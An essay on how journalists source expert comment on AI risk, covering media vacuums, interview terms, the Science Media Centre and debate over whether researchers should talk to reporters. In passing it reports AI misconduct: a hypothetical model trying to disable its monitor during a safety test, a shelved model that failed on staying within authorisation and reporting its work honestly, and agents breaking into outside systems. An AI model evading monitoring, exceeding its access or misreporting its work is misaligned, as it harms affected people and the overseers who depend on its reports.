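# Scientists, journalists and AI risk: what happens when experts do not respond

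## How experts come to be quoted in AI news, and what a media vacuum is

Few reporters can judge for themselves whether a new AI model is dangerous or whether a company's account of a failure is plausible, so they look for researchers who can, and quote them. Choosing whom to interview and quote is called sourcing. Often the researchers don't answer, or reporters don't reach them, and the story appears anyway. A media vacuum is a period in which a story about AI circulates without comment from a qualified researcher.

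People who work on the problem disagree about who is at fault. Some think researchers should answer the press, some think declining is often right, and some think reporters ask the wrong people. To judge between these views, readers need to know how a quotation gets into an article and what may have happened when there is none. Much of the evidence comes from food, health and climate news, which scholars have studied for longer than they have studied AI news.

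### The reporters

Few journalists cover AI. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist and the grants director of Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and funds AI reporters, estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered it full time and roughly 100 part time. This is one person's rough count, though he is well placed to make it, and the numbers have probably risen since, because newsrooms were adding AI posts even while they cut others.

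In Daniel Filan's interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), Hashim blamed the shortage mainly on money. The news business is struggling financially, and AI also moves faster than an outlet can build a desk to cover it. Most of the coverage appears in technology publications such as The Verge and Ars Technica, though the big American newspapers now have reporters on the beat. AI reporters tell him they would like to cover far more than they have time for. Hashim's employer exists to remedy this shortage, which gives him a reason to stress it, but his account is unsurprising given how newsrooms have shrunk.

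A reporter who writes about chip exports on Monday and a safety test on Wednesday cannot be expert in both, and depends on knowing whom to call. Employers look for this skill. A TechCrunch advertisement, listed on the Talking Biz News page *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, sought a senior AI reporter who would thrive on "cultivating sources". Tarbell's fellowship combines a ten-week course with nine months in a newsroom (Bloomberg and the Guardian were among the hosts in 2025), and Hashim told Filan that the organisation spends a lot of time introducing fellows to experts they can call later. A funder with its own view of how much AI matters therefore has some influence over which experts reporters know.

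Hashim also said that many people in the industry think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all or nearly all of what a human can, is possible and close. In his experience, most journalists do not believe this, and many take the talk for marketing. He thought their scepticism was justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but he still wanted reporters to think through what would follow if the industry were right. Filan had noticed that magazines run sympathetic profiles of people who expect such AI soon, while political coverage ignores the subject. Hashim thought this was because journalists treat the idea as an interesting oddity. This affects sourcing, because a reporter who sees a researcher as a curiosity will ask for a life story instead of treating the researcher as an authority on what is true.

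### From tip to publication

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a reporter at a national newspaper hears one morning from someone inside an AI company that its newest model tried to disable the software monitoring it during a safety test. A rival reporter may have the same tip, and the editor wants the story by the end of the afternoon.

The reporter now needs two kinds of source. Someone with direct knowledge has to confirm that the test took place, because newsrooms do not normally print second-hand rumour. Someone else has to say whether the test matters, and this should be independent comment, meaning an assessment by an expert who neither did the work nor works for the company. The reporter usually starts with people they have quoted before, then tries researchers who have published relevant papers and the university press offices that put journalists in touch with staff. In some countries,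 a specialised press office also sends many newsrooms a rapid reaction, a set of expert quotes gathered within hours of a story.

When reporters are on deadline, an expert's availability counts for a lot. In *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety*, a participant in the long dispute over radiation from wireless devices complained that stories on the subject often come from outspoken "experts" of doubtful standing, and recalled a Taiwanese reporter pleading for scientists to supply correct information. This is an anecdote from someone who takes a side, but the same thing could plausibly happen on any technical beat, since reporters can more easily quote an expert who answers before the deadline.

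A journalist approaches a researcher with a press request, a message asking for an interview, a quote or background help. *How to Talk to Journalists*, a guide for researchers by a journalist who has covered AI for more than a year, describes what happens next. The conversation will probably be a call, since many journalists prefer talking to writing. The researcher can ask beforehand what topics the reporter has in mind, though the reporter seldom has a full list of questions yet. During the call, the researcher can also ask what the angle is, who else the reporter is speaking to, what those people have said so far and when the article will come out. The guide recommends choosing one to three main points in advance and finding simple analogies for them, because details get lost between the researcher, the reporter and the editors, even when the reporter has understood everything.

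Meanwhile, the reporter has written to the company's press office, which may send a statement, offer an interview on certain terms, or not reply. A request to an academic may also go through a press office, and researchers cite their employers' rules as one reason for staying silent.

After the interview, the reporter may have twenty minutes of a professor's explanation and room for two sentences of it. Editors cut for length and keep what they think readers will care about, which is often not what the expert thought was at stake. The guide describes interviewees who quietly ask to go off the record and then share something too minor for any editor to print, such as a mild doubt about one university's robotics software. Errors that survive the edit tend to stay, since journalists and editors dislike making corrections.

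Reporters may write near the end of an article that a company "did not respond to a request for comment", to show that they gave the subject of the story a chance to answer. Readers can't tell from this whether the request was sent three days or forty minutes before publication, or whether it reached anyone who could reply. Outlets mostly use the line for the people and companies a story is about, so an article normally doesn't mention an outside expert who ignored the reporter's email.

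### The terms of an interview

Before the researcher tells the reporter anything, the two have to agree on what the reporter may do with it. *On the record* means the reporter may quote the researcher by name. *On background* means the reporter may use the material but identify the researcher only by a description both have agreed on. *Deep background*, which is rarer, lets the reporter use the information without attributing it to any person or organisation. It suits a researcher who wants to explain the stages of training a model to someone new to the subject. *Off the record* means the reporter may not publish what the researcher said, but can take the information to other people, get them to confirm it, and attribute it to them.

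Sources use these phrases loosely and often say "off the record" when they mean "on background". The guide therefore recommends that sources drop the jargon and ask the journalist two questions: "To whom will you attribute this?" and "Will you quote me or paraphrase?" Readers give more weight to "a researcher at the company" than to "someone familiar with the matter", but the more specific wording also makes the source easier to identify.

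Sources need to agree terms before they speak, because everything is on the record unless the reporter has accepted other terms. If a source makes a remark and then declares it off the record, the reporter may refuse. The guide's cautionary example is Lindsey Halligan, a US prosecutor who tried to impose such terms on a reporter after sending the messages. Journalists keep these agreements chiefly because their professional reputation depends on it. An agreement covers only publication, so a source who wants the conversation itself to remain secret has to ask for that separately.

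The guide's writer thinks speaking on the record is almost always the right choice for an expert whom a reporter asks for an explanation or assessment. People with inside information have more to weigh and more to watch for. For example, a reporter trying to confirm a tip may bluff by asking why the chief executive fired a team, in order to find out whether anyone lost a job.

Under an *embargo*, a company or journal gives a reporter material early, and the reporter agrees not to publish before a set time. This extra time can determine whether independent comment is possible at all. A reporter with three days has a fair chance of finding a busy researcher who will read the paper, while one who learns of the same result from a company's public blog post may have only an hour to find someone.

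### What a missing quotation can mean

When an article quotes no researcher, readers can't tell why. A researcher may have decided not to comment, perhaps for good reasons, missed the email in a full inbox, or replied the next morning, after the story was out. All three are non-response, because a reporter asked for comment and didn't get it in time. It is not non-response if the reporter never asked a researcher who had the relevant knowledge and may well have published it. Nor is it non-response if a researcher answered at length but was cut during editing, though readers will assume that researcher was silent too.

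The problem is different when a company withholds facts that only it has. In the invented case, nobody outside the company knows how many times the model targeted its monitor or what instructions it had. An independent researcher who is willing to talk can explain whether such a test means much, but cannot provide the test logs.

Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén (2011), in *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten*, proposed a similar classification for chemical risks, using dioxins in the Baltic Sea as one case. They sorted missing information by whether access to it is restricted or open, and by whether its loss is deliberate or accidental. The company in the example practises what they call deliberate non-disclosure, for which they list motives ranging from trade secrecy to a sincere wish not to alarm people over a small risk. A researcher who would gladly talk but lacks the time, skill or platform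 is a case of unintentional non-disclosure. A newsroom that contacts no experts fits what they call conscious rejection, in which a person or organisation chooses not to obtain available information because it seems useless or too much trouble.

These categories overlap, as Lyytimäki and colleagues admit. A researcher who leaves an email unanswered for a week because the story looks contentious has partly chosen not to reply and partly forgotten to. But the distinctions matter for any proposed remedy, because interview training might help a willing but unpractised scientist, yet would do nothing about a company's secrecy or about experts whom reporters never contact.

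### The information vacuum

The worry that something worse will fill a silence about risk predates AI journalism. In *Mad Cows and Mother's Milk* (1997), Douglas Powell and William Leiss described a "risk information vacuum", the gap left when institutions fail to explain the science of a high-profile risk to the public. Their cases included mad cow disease, silicone breast implants and the industrial chemicals that collect in breast milk. They argued that institutions routinely failed in this way, which made controversies harder to manage and often very expensive. The second edition (2004) adds climate change and gene technology to the cases, and has a chapter on the "pall of silence" over the risks of plant biotechnology.

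Powell and colleagues applied the idea of a vacuum to a smaller case in a paper for an official review of meat inspection in Ontario, which the review summarised in its chapter *Role of Communication in Meat Safety*. During a recall of products from Aylmer Meat Packers in August 2003, spokespeople from several provincial ministries gave out limited and partly contradictory information. Powell and colleagues wrote that the resulting vacuum caused suspicion and confusion, which damaged the confidence of consumers and businesses. They compared it with the month in which the Belgian government failed to disclose that dioxin had entered the food chain. In both cases, attention moved from the food to the government's conduct. They thought that if an organisation does not put out its own message, others, perhaps with a vested interest, will put one out for it, which may or may not be true.

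Scholars of corporate communication applied the same idea to organisations in a crisis. *Dealing with external stakeholders during the crisis* (Pang, 2013) attributes the vacuum to public demand for information. People turn to the media to find out what has happened, and the media press for immediate answers, which increases the demand. The paper repeats a practitioner's maxim: "In the absence of information, misinformation becomes news." *Explicating the information vacuum* (Woon and Pang, 2017) analyses print and social media from five international crises and describes how a vacuum develops in a four-stage model. The vacuum opens when an organisation does not meet the demand for information. Poor communication deepens it, bringing media hype and public confusion. It begins to close once the organisation supplies information or offers a solution, results or compensation.

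Woon and Pang count an unclear or inadequate answer as silence too. They separate natural silence, when an organisation cannot yet get hold of the facts or pass them on, from strategic silence, when it chooses to hold back. (In arguments about the press, strategic silence has a narrower sense: withholding comment on purpose so as not to spread a story or lend it weight.)

Staying silent in a crisis can sometimes protect an organisation's image. *When silence is golden* (Le, Teo and colleagues, 2019) examined eight crises in which an organisation or a leader had deliberately kept quiet, including a phone maker investigating handsets that caught fire and a Vietnamese organisation that withheld information about industrial pollution for nearly three months. Silence meant to avoid or hide an issue made the crisis worse and hurt the organisation's image when others forced it to speak, but silence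 meant only to delay could protect that image if the organisation stayed quiet until it was ready and then spoke as planned. Eight cases, followed through English-language news, are weak evidence for a general rule. Le and colleagues also judged success by the organisation's image, which can survive a silence even when the public learns nothing.

Swain's *Explanation of Risk and Uncertainty in News Coverage of an Anthrax Attack* gives more direct evidence of what the news contains at such times. Swain coded 833 American stories about the 2001 anthrax attacks by fixed rules and counted what they contained, a method called content analysis. Speculation, unnamed sources and the rhetoric of outrage were among the main features that conveyed uncertainty. This is roughly what the vacuum theory predicts, but one would expect the same of any frightening event whose culprit nobody knows. The anthrax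 coverage therefore cannot show how much of the speculation a better supply of experts would have displaced.

Most of this work concerns organisations that hold the facts and have a duty to explain them to the public. AI companies are in that position, but independent researchers are not, because they hold a judgement and have no duty to comment. Powell and Leiss's account comes closer to the researchers' case, because the vacuum they describe can form over years in which people who understand a risk do not explain it, well before any reporter has a deadline. Hashim sees something like this in AI policy. In the interview with Filan, he gave the example of compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. He thought plenty of people had good reasons for favouring them, but few had set those reasons out well, and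 hardly anyone had done it briefly. Filan had found the same in AI safety, where people would make arguments in conversation that they had never published. A reporter on deadline cannot look up an unpublished argument and can only hope to reach someone who knows it.

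## The view that researchers should answer the press

People who think researchers should answer the press ask what an article published without an expert's comments would have contained if one had responded. Fiona Fox, who runs a press office for science in London, thinks scientists owe the public an explanation and that newsrooms will use one if it comes quickly. A journalist who covers AI tells people worried about the technology that talking to reporters is an easy way to influence companies and governments.

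### The Science Media Centre

Fox traces her office, the Science Media Centre (SMC), to a 1985 report that the geneticist Walter Bodmer produced for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Re-committing to public engagement right now is more radical than you think* (2026), she recalls that most scientists at the time kept away from the public and distrusted the few colleagues who enjoyed dealing with the media. Bodmer argued that publicly funded scientists have a duty to engage the public, and that they would have to "accept the media's constraints" and convey information "on the journalists' terms".

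British scientists set up the SMC in 2002, after public rows over the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella), genetically modified (GM) crops and research on animals. Fox described the GM row on a 2022 podcast from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. The BBC had made a two-hour Saturday-night drama, written by the editor of the Guardian, in which genetic material spread from a trial crop to animals and then to people, with catastrophic results. Scientists, including the programme's adviser, thought this possible in theory but very unlikely. Fox accepted that drama could be far-fetched, but she objected that the BBC promoted this one as a contribution to public debate, with an online discussion and a studio panel to follow, without holding it to the accuracy standards it applies to news.

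The SMC's founders asked it to improve the science that reached the public through the media but didn't say how. Fox and her colleagues spent a year or two working that out. No editor would take instructions from a small charity created by scientists, so Fox's team looked for what she calls "pinch points", places where they could make a practical difference to what a newsroom produced.

The SMC gathers expert comments on breaking news. When Fox heard on the radio that a Chinese scientist had edited the genomes of two babies, she searched a database of about 3,000 senior scientists by keyword, found perhaps 30 to 50 specialists, and asked them to drop everything and comment. The first few comments usually arrive within an hour, and the SMC sends them to newsrooms as a rapid reaction. A reporter who has only just heard the story then has relevant experts on the record, and with a dozen quotes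 can also see how far they agree. In this case nearly all condemned the experiment, so the reporter could safely write that scientists had condemned it.

The SMC does something similar for new studies in journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, which it often sees two or three days before the embargo lifts. Answering the press about these studies can reduce coverage of a weak story or stop it altogether. Fox's stock example is a paper linking coffee to cancer. Outside experts read it and reply that it is well designed but small and observational, so it cannot show that coffee causes cancer, and that good randomised trials found no link. The story then appears on page six instead of the front page. Fox said the SMC's favourite days are when a reporter writes back to say they have asked the editor not to run the story at all.

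Fox thinks scientists are needed for this because editors treat whatever is new as significant. Her example was statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Huge randomised trials had looked for side effects over many years and found very small ones. Then a university would publish a small observational study in which 20% of patients reported side effects, and newsrooms would give it the same weight as all the earlier evidence. A scientist who knows the field can correct this in the 20 minutes that Fox asks for.

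By 2026 Fox feared that scientists were losing the habit of answering the press. She had led the drafting of a chapter on media and misinformation for the Royal Society's update of the Bodmer report, and her working group sensed that commitment to the media "might be in retreat". They attributed this to toxic public debate, more cautious and corporate universities, and tighter budgets, among other things. The chapter recommends that universities and funders value communication as part of research and fund it. These claims rest on the impressions of people who work in the field. Fox has a stake in the question, since her office cannot function unless scientists answer, but she is also unusually well placed to notice if they stop.

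A research communications officer told Fox that the chapter read "like old generals still fighting the last war", because it focused so much on the news media. The criticism also partly applies to the SMC. In 2022 it had five press officers and did no work on social media, where Fox conceded that most disinformation circulates. She replied that many of the stories people share there begin in mainstream news, and that readers returned to mainstream news "in droves" during the pandemic.

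### Who speaks when researchers don't

AI has no evidence comparable to the statin trials to draw on, and many people have a stake in how the press covers it. In *Why Talk to Journalists*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, an AI journalist argues that people working on AI safety should talk to reporters. If they hope to reduce the risk by getting companies, politicians or the public to act, the journalist argues, they can reach all three through the news. Stories about OpenAI's GPT-4o model and "AI psychosis", the delusions that some users developed while talking to chatbots, also reached OpenAI's investors and staff, whose pressure can change what a company does about safety.

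The journalist warns that a researcher who refuses to talk to the press will "cede the discourse to the least scrupulous sources". These are likely to include public relations staff at the AI companies, "e/acc zealots" (effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible) and people like David Sacks, the investor who became a White House adviser on AI. The journalist says they will happily plant misleading stories that make safety researchers look bad. The journalist has little patience with researchers who stay away because they dislike the quality of AI coverage, since they could help improve it. Those who already work in AI safety know the subject, so getting them to talk costs less than training reporters, as Tarbell does.

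The journalist also thinks that articles are easy to influence, and cites as proof a CNN report on a suicide involving ChatGPT. CNN quoted a former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The former employee said that "the race is incredibly intense" and that the top companies were "all rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out". In the journalist's view, this source connected a single death to the wider problem of safety, a connection the reporter might not have seen or had the authority to make alone.

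The example supports this view less than it appears to. The former employee described commercial rivalry, and readers would have to make the connection to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The finished article doesn't show what the reporter would have written without the quote. The source was also worth quoting because they had worked at OpenAI, which is a good reason for employees to talk to reporters but gives professors less reason to return a reporter's call. The journalist separately advises employees who might one day become whistleblowers to get some low-stakes practice first.

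The warning about unscrupulous sources is more persuasive, and Powell and colleagues said much the same about governments during food scares. Still, it depends on a reporter turning to a lobbyist after failing to reach one researcher, and the reporter may call another researcher instead. A refusal does the public very little harm when ten people could give roughly the same comment, but it may do a lot when only two could.

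One reader found the post unsettling and called its outlook "Machiavellian". The journalist had called sources' psychology "unknowable" and listed motives for talking to the press, including publicity, gossip, status, slandering competitors and a sense of obligation. The reader thought obligation was the obvious explanation and that most people care more about the public good than about getting ahead. The journalist partly agreed, conceding that journalists tend to be cynical and that some sources do have altruistic reasons.

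The complaint also matters because the journalist promises researchers a chance to "steer the discourse according to your specific threat models", meaning their own accounts of how AI might do harm. A reporter who reads that has reason to treat the next safety researcher as another lobbyist. The post's safeguard is that sources should say only true things, which rules out lying but not misleading people by picking the true statements that suit a cause. The SMC has a stricter rule. During the pandemic, reporters at newspapers for and against lockdown asked it for a scientist who would support or condemn the government. Fox says it refused every time and offered instead to put an open question to its whole list and pass on whatever came back.

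### Saying yes to everything

The least cautious version of the view dates from spring 2023, when AI risk suddenly became news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, had spoken to CBS, *Time* had published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, and a Fox News reporter had raised the subject at a White House briefing. *Keep Making AI Safety News*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this attention probably the best thing to have happened to AI safety so far. The post predicted that the attention would fade unless people kept it going, and advised them "just to say yes to any media coverage". It treated careful wording and avoiding hostile reporters as much less important. Its example was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor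 who accepted every invitation during the 2020 Democratic primary and later became US transportation secretary.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that he would rather speak the truth than get coverage. Another commenter objected that the post had not told anyone to lie, and that speaking imprecisely is very different from speaking falsely. Pace answered that people who comment on breaking news are under pressure. They are taking in new information while powerful people want them to say particular things and the interviewer wants them to play a part, such as the enemy of the AI companies or the extremist. It takes effort to avoid playing the part and saying something they don't believe, and it is even harder for someone who has just decided to worry less about wording.

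He also doubted that attention generally helps a cause. Global warming got plenty of attention and became a partisan issue, and the post did not address how the same might happen to AI or who might try to take over the subject. He thought hostile reporters could seriously harm people outside the establishment.

Pace did want experts to speak publicly, in their usual way and to people who respect an argument. He admired Yudkowsky's *Time* essay because it sounded like everything else Yudkowsky writes. His main disagreement is with Bodmer, who told scientists to accept the journalists' terms. Pace thinks experts should keep talking as they normally do, especially when their subject is in the news. Scientists can't fully follow both pieces of advice, because a careful researcher often uses more qualifications than a news article has room for. Pace's own reply in the exchange was a small example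 of this care. He posted one line, then at once rewrote it at length to make sure its sentences were true, and apologised for the confusion. He suggested that the mistake might reflect the disagreement. An interviewee on live television can't rewrite an answer, but a scientist who sends a written comment can reread it first.

### What scientists owe

Fox and Bodmer speak of a duty, which would apply even to researchers who have no cause to promote and don't enjoy interviews. *Are scientists who don't engage with the public obliged to engage*, a post from Scientific American's former blog network, analyzes the idea more carefully than either of them does.

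The argument starts from the claim that scientists have a duty to share what they know, especially when people need it to deal with a pressing problem or when public money paid for the research. For readers who think "duty" is too strong, self-interest is another reason, since scientists have to live with the decisions a badly informed public makes. But universities train scientists to write papers and grant proposals, and reward them for it. Few scientists learn to explain their work to outsiders, and few have time, so journalists do most of the explaining. The blogger asks whether scientists, if they owe the public an explanation and leave journalists to give it, also owe the journalists some help.

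Many scientists would answer that they do less harm by avoiding the press, because they expect reporters to misunderstand the science, to have settled on the story already, or to present each week's paper as a breakthrough. The blogger finds this understandable but thinks it overlooks what happens if journalists "try to tell the story anyway" without help from anyone who knows the field. The blogger concludes that scientists should think about how to support the reporters doing this work, and that institutions should give scientists training and credit for it.

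That mildness seems right, because the argument does not establish a duty to answer every press request. Scientists' duty is to the public, and they can meet it in other ways, such as writing an article or giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. A whole field can also share the duty. If somebody competent answers, the public has what it needed, and the other forty people on the SMC's list have done nothing wrong. By this argument, a field does fail the public if everyone in it leaves the answering to someone else, and a database like the SMC's is a sensible way to avoid that.

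The argument is hard to apply to AI. Companies employ many of the experts, so the appeal to public funding does not cover them. The appeal to pressing problems does, and it probably applies more strongly to them than to anyone else, because they know things that nobody outside the companies can find out. For academics, the difficulty is different. The duty in the Scientific American post is to share knowledge that scientists have built, but reporters usually want an opinion on something a company has just done, and an academic may know only what was in the news.

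### The reactions to GPT-6.1 Astra

The SMC faced a case of this kind in September 2026. On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). The model had been due in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work back to the user (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems, including Australian government websites, so the news mattered to more people than the company's customers.

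The next day the SMC issued a rapid reaction, which it also published as *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. It contained four questions answered by Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The first three asked whether he welcomed the decision, whether he could explain the concerns about scope, authorisation and reporting back, and whether the flaws posed a genuine risk to the wider public. The fourth asked whether companies and governments should consider slowing AI development, or whether there was "too much dystopian narrative". This last question is less open than Fox's account of the method would suggest, because it offers the expert two positions to choose between.

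Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, and Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, sent comments too. So did Junade Ali, a software engineer whom the Science Media Centre had also quoted on the launch of GPT-5.

Barez, Newman-Griffis and Baronchelli approved of OpenAI's decision. Baronchelli found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Barez and Newman-Griffis added that companies should not make such choices alone. Barez wanted independent oversight, and Newman-Griffis wanted government-led regulation.

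They disagreed about slowing AI down. Barez saw "real momentum for a slowdown" among the leading developers, and thought the hard part was deciding what to do with a pause and how to have outsiders evaluate the models without letting the companies take control of the rules. Newman-Griffis said that slowing down "isn't the point", and that the more companies talk about it, the less actually changes. Baronchelli favoured slowing the deployment of risky systems while continuing the research needed to understand them.

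Barez said that the flaws could pose serious risks to the public, especially if a model had access to people's data and accounts. Baronchelli agreed that there was a real risk, and gave one reason from his own research. Tests on a single agent do not always predict what a group of agents will do, so a failure to respect limits could grow as agents interact. But he said the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained its terms, and gave his own reading of them.

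Some outlets had published before any of this could reach them. CNA published its story at 11.34 on Monday night, London time, and IANS, an Indian news agency, followed at 5.30 the next morning. Without an outside expert, IANS explained that the flaws matter because an agent carries out steps on a computer, so a user needs to know whether it kept to the task and whether its account of what it did is reliable. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* repeated the company's phrase about the bar in its headline. A service that relies on London scientists reading their morning email will often be late for a story that breaks in California.

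Young (2026) had more time, writing *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* for the British magazine *Business Matters* on Tuesday afternoon. Young quoted three outside experts, none of whom was Barez, Newman-Griffis, Baronchelli or Ali. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed the decision and called for independent, government-approved regulators. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge had told the BBC that independent tests were "critical". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thought it "kind of crazy" that companies were still pushing ahead after the summer's incidents. Young credits Neff's remark to the BBC but gives no source for Cohn's, which might have come from an interview, from his institute or through the SMC.

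Jackson (2026) also used none of the SMC's experts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an opinion piece for *Transformer*, a publication about AI for which Hashim also writes. He reached much the same conclusion as they did, that OpenAI had probably decided well but that a private company should not be the one deciding. He knew that the government's AI Security Institute had reported the day before on unsanctioned attacks by the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. He quoted Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, and did not need to interview him because Kirk had posted his assessment publicly.

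Two articles can't settle whether a national newspaper or broadcaster used the SMC's quotes that day, but they do show how easily a particular comment can turn out to be redundant. Young's readers heard from independent experts that outsiders should check AI models, which is most of what Barez and Newman-Griffis would have told them. They did not hear Newman-Griffis's doubts about slowing down, or Baronchelli's caution that nobody outside OpenAI could say how dangerous this model was. Editors cut that kind of caution first, though it may have been the most useful sentence in the set.

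### Ready-made quotes

Critics of the SMC say that ready-made quotes make reporters passive. On the Reuters Institute podcast, Fox presented copying as an attraction of the service, which gives journalists "a stock of quotes that they can copy and paste". She said reporters want this because their workload has grown. When the SMC began, a reporter might have had all day to write one or two articles for the next morning's paper. Some years later, the same reporter was writing five or six for the web and asking for whole fact sheets to copy.

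So the SMC did not create the pressure, though it may make it easier for newsrooms to tolerate. A reporter who pastes in a quote has not asked the expert any follow-up questions, and in the Astra case there were obvious ones, such as what evidence Barez had of momentum for a slowdown. But a reporter with an hour and six articles to write was not going to conduct a searching interview, and would more likely have printed Jain's statement on its own. A pasted quote is therefore better compared with no independent comment at all, and by that standard the SMC does well, provided that its quotes are good. Fox's evidence that they improve articles is mainly what reporters have told her, which is weaker than a content analysis would be.

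The other criticism is that the service favours established science. Its design gives this some support, since scientists founded it, the experts in its database are senior, and Fox wants coverage to reflect the weight of scientific opinion. The service may take no more than 5% of its running costs from one source (about £30,000 in 2022), which protects it from capture by any single funder but can't prevent a bias that most of the funders and experts share.

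For vaccines or statins, a lean towards established opinion is mostly good, because large bodies of evidence support it. Reporters who quoted one doctor on each side of the MMR argument would have misled their readers. AI risk has no comparable body of evidence, and its experts disagree about basic matters, as three of them did over slowing down. Suppose the SMC writes to 40 AI researchers, eight reply within the hour, and seven of those eight agree. The eight are whoever was free that morning and felt sure enough to comment quickly, and people who are unsure whether a risk is serious probably take longer to answer. A reporter who wrote that "scientists" share the view of those seven could therefore be wrong, although the same wording was safe for the gene-edited babies.

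## The view that declining is often right

Some researchers don't answer a reporter's email because they are busy or nervous, but others have decided that answering would do more harm than good. Much of the written case for declining comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many people in AI safety came to the subject through the movement, and for years its central organisation told members to be wary of the press.

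### The Centre for Effective Altruism's advice

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences and online forum. In a post for members whom journalists had contacted, CEA advised against giving interviews on the spot, even at a social event. It recommended that members reply quickly, offer to talk another time, and find out before the interview what the journalist had previously written and whether the article would appear without them. CEA compared an interview to a speech in front of thousands or millions of people, which few would give without rehearsing, and called interviews "very risky" for anyone without training and practice.

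A volunteer with a day job could reasonably have read that as a ban, though it isn't one. Julia Wise (2022), in *EA will likely get more attention soon*, described CEA's advice as "mostly cautionary". Arepo (2022), a forum member, argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that CEA's influence made the advice, in effect, policy for the whole movement. Arepo had also heard of an organisation that missed out on funding partly because it was too accommodating to the media, though this is hearsay. Another member reported that CEA had privately discouraged them from giving interviews, but had accepted their reasons for wanting to and provided training.

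The advice became stricter in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors. JKM, a forum member, planned to ignore a reporter's message, having "nothing to say anyway". CEA told organisers of local groups to "politely decline" interviews for a few weeks, because it expected them to be harder than usual and had no staff free to train anyone. In the same discussion, *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters". He made an exception for reporters one knows who have covered familiar subjects accurately and fairly.

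JKM had a strong reason to decline, since someone who runs a local group knows nothing about an exchange's accounts and could give a reporter only a reaction, not information. The same goes for a machine-learning researcher asked about the power grid. When people who do know something stay silent, the public may draw its own conclusions. *Towards a theory of silence as a political strategy*, an essay on leaders who unexpectedly refuse to speak, argues that people read such silence as mystery, uncertainty, passivity or giving up. Its example is President Carter, who went quiet for ten days in July 1979. Few readers notice when an ordinary researcher declines, since articles seldom mention it, but they might notice if Geoffrey Hinton did.

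### Losing control of a quotation

Reporters choose which of a source's words to print, and somebody else may write the headline. Nathan Young, in *Advice for journalists*, says he deals with journalists "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". He had spoken to them about ten times and been quoted in about five articles. He says he vaguely remembers two journalists mangling his words and several articles having misleading titles. The apologies were so offhand that he felt this must happen all the time. He also objects to the convention that everything is on the record until both sides agree otherwise. He would expect a friend to be upset if he repeated their remark under their name without asking, and he finds it bizarre that journalists reverse this rule.

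Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Arepo that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, much like "don't smoke". He said almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community in the previous ten years had regretted it, because journalists twisted their words and left them no way to correct the record. When another member questioned this, he conceded that he might have heard more about the bad cases.

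Elizabeth, who also replied to Arepo, gave an example from Seattle. A journalist was supposedly writing about young philanthropists, but her article was about how awful they were for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera. Elizabeth's quote accurately reflected her opinion, but she felt it made her sound like an idiot. Two other members disagreed and thought the movement came across reasonably well in the article.

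Nathan Young doesn't conclude that people should say nothing. He asks for the whole conversation to be off the record, then approves particular quotes, and says he almost always gives some. He also asks reporters to take responsibility for their headlines. Of the two reporters he has asked, only the one who agreed got a quote. Readers objected that at many outlets someone else writes the headlines, so the reporter can't promise anything. Young thought reporters had more influence than they admit. *How to Talk to Journalists* agrees with most of his complaints and still favours talking, but adds that some publications don't let sources approve quotes.

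A more serious objection was that journalists who followed Nathan Young's rules could not expose the powerful. The reporter Kelsey Piper published her conversation with Bankman-Fried after FTX failed, and he would hardly have approved it. This is a good reason not to let a chief executive veto quotes. The objection matters much less for an outside researcher explaining somebody else's safety test, because the public loses little if the researcher can correct a sentence before it appears.

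Some experts set terms so strict that they amount to a refusal. Yudkowsky sometimes offers to answer important questions off the record, and only one reporter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had accepted. He concluded that the others were not interested in knowledge. But *How to Talk to Journalists* describes such conversations as nearly worthless to both sides, so a reporter with an article to finish might want to learn and still turn the offer down.

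The useful comparison is between the published article and the one the reporter would have written without the source, but these stories compare the article with what the source hoped for. John Maxwell, who also replied to Arepo, proposed flipping a coin for every interview request and comparing the results. He was partly joking, but nobody in the discussion had better evidence. One member had the impression that the worst articles about the movement generally contained no interviews.

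Arepo's own example was a hotel in Blackpool that housed effective altruists. A journalist from The Economist wanted to visit, and the residents, on a friend's advice, turned him away at the door. He wrote the article anyway, reporting that none of them was keen to talk and quoting a neighbouring hotelier swearing about the noise. The friend later said that the hotel had been full, that she had been exhausted from running retreats there, and that she had given the journalist the owner's address. She didn't know whether he would have mocked them less or more if she had let him in.

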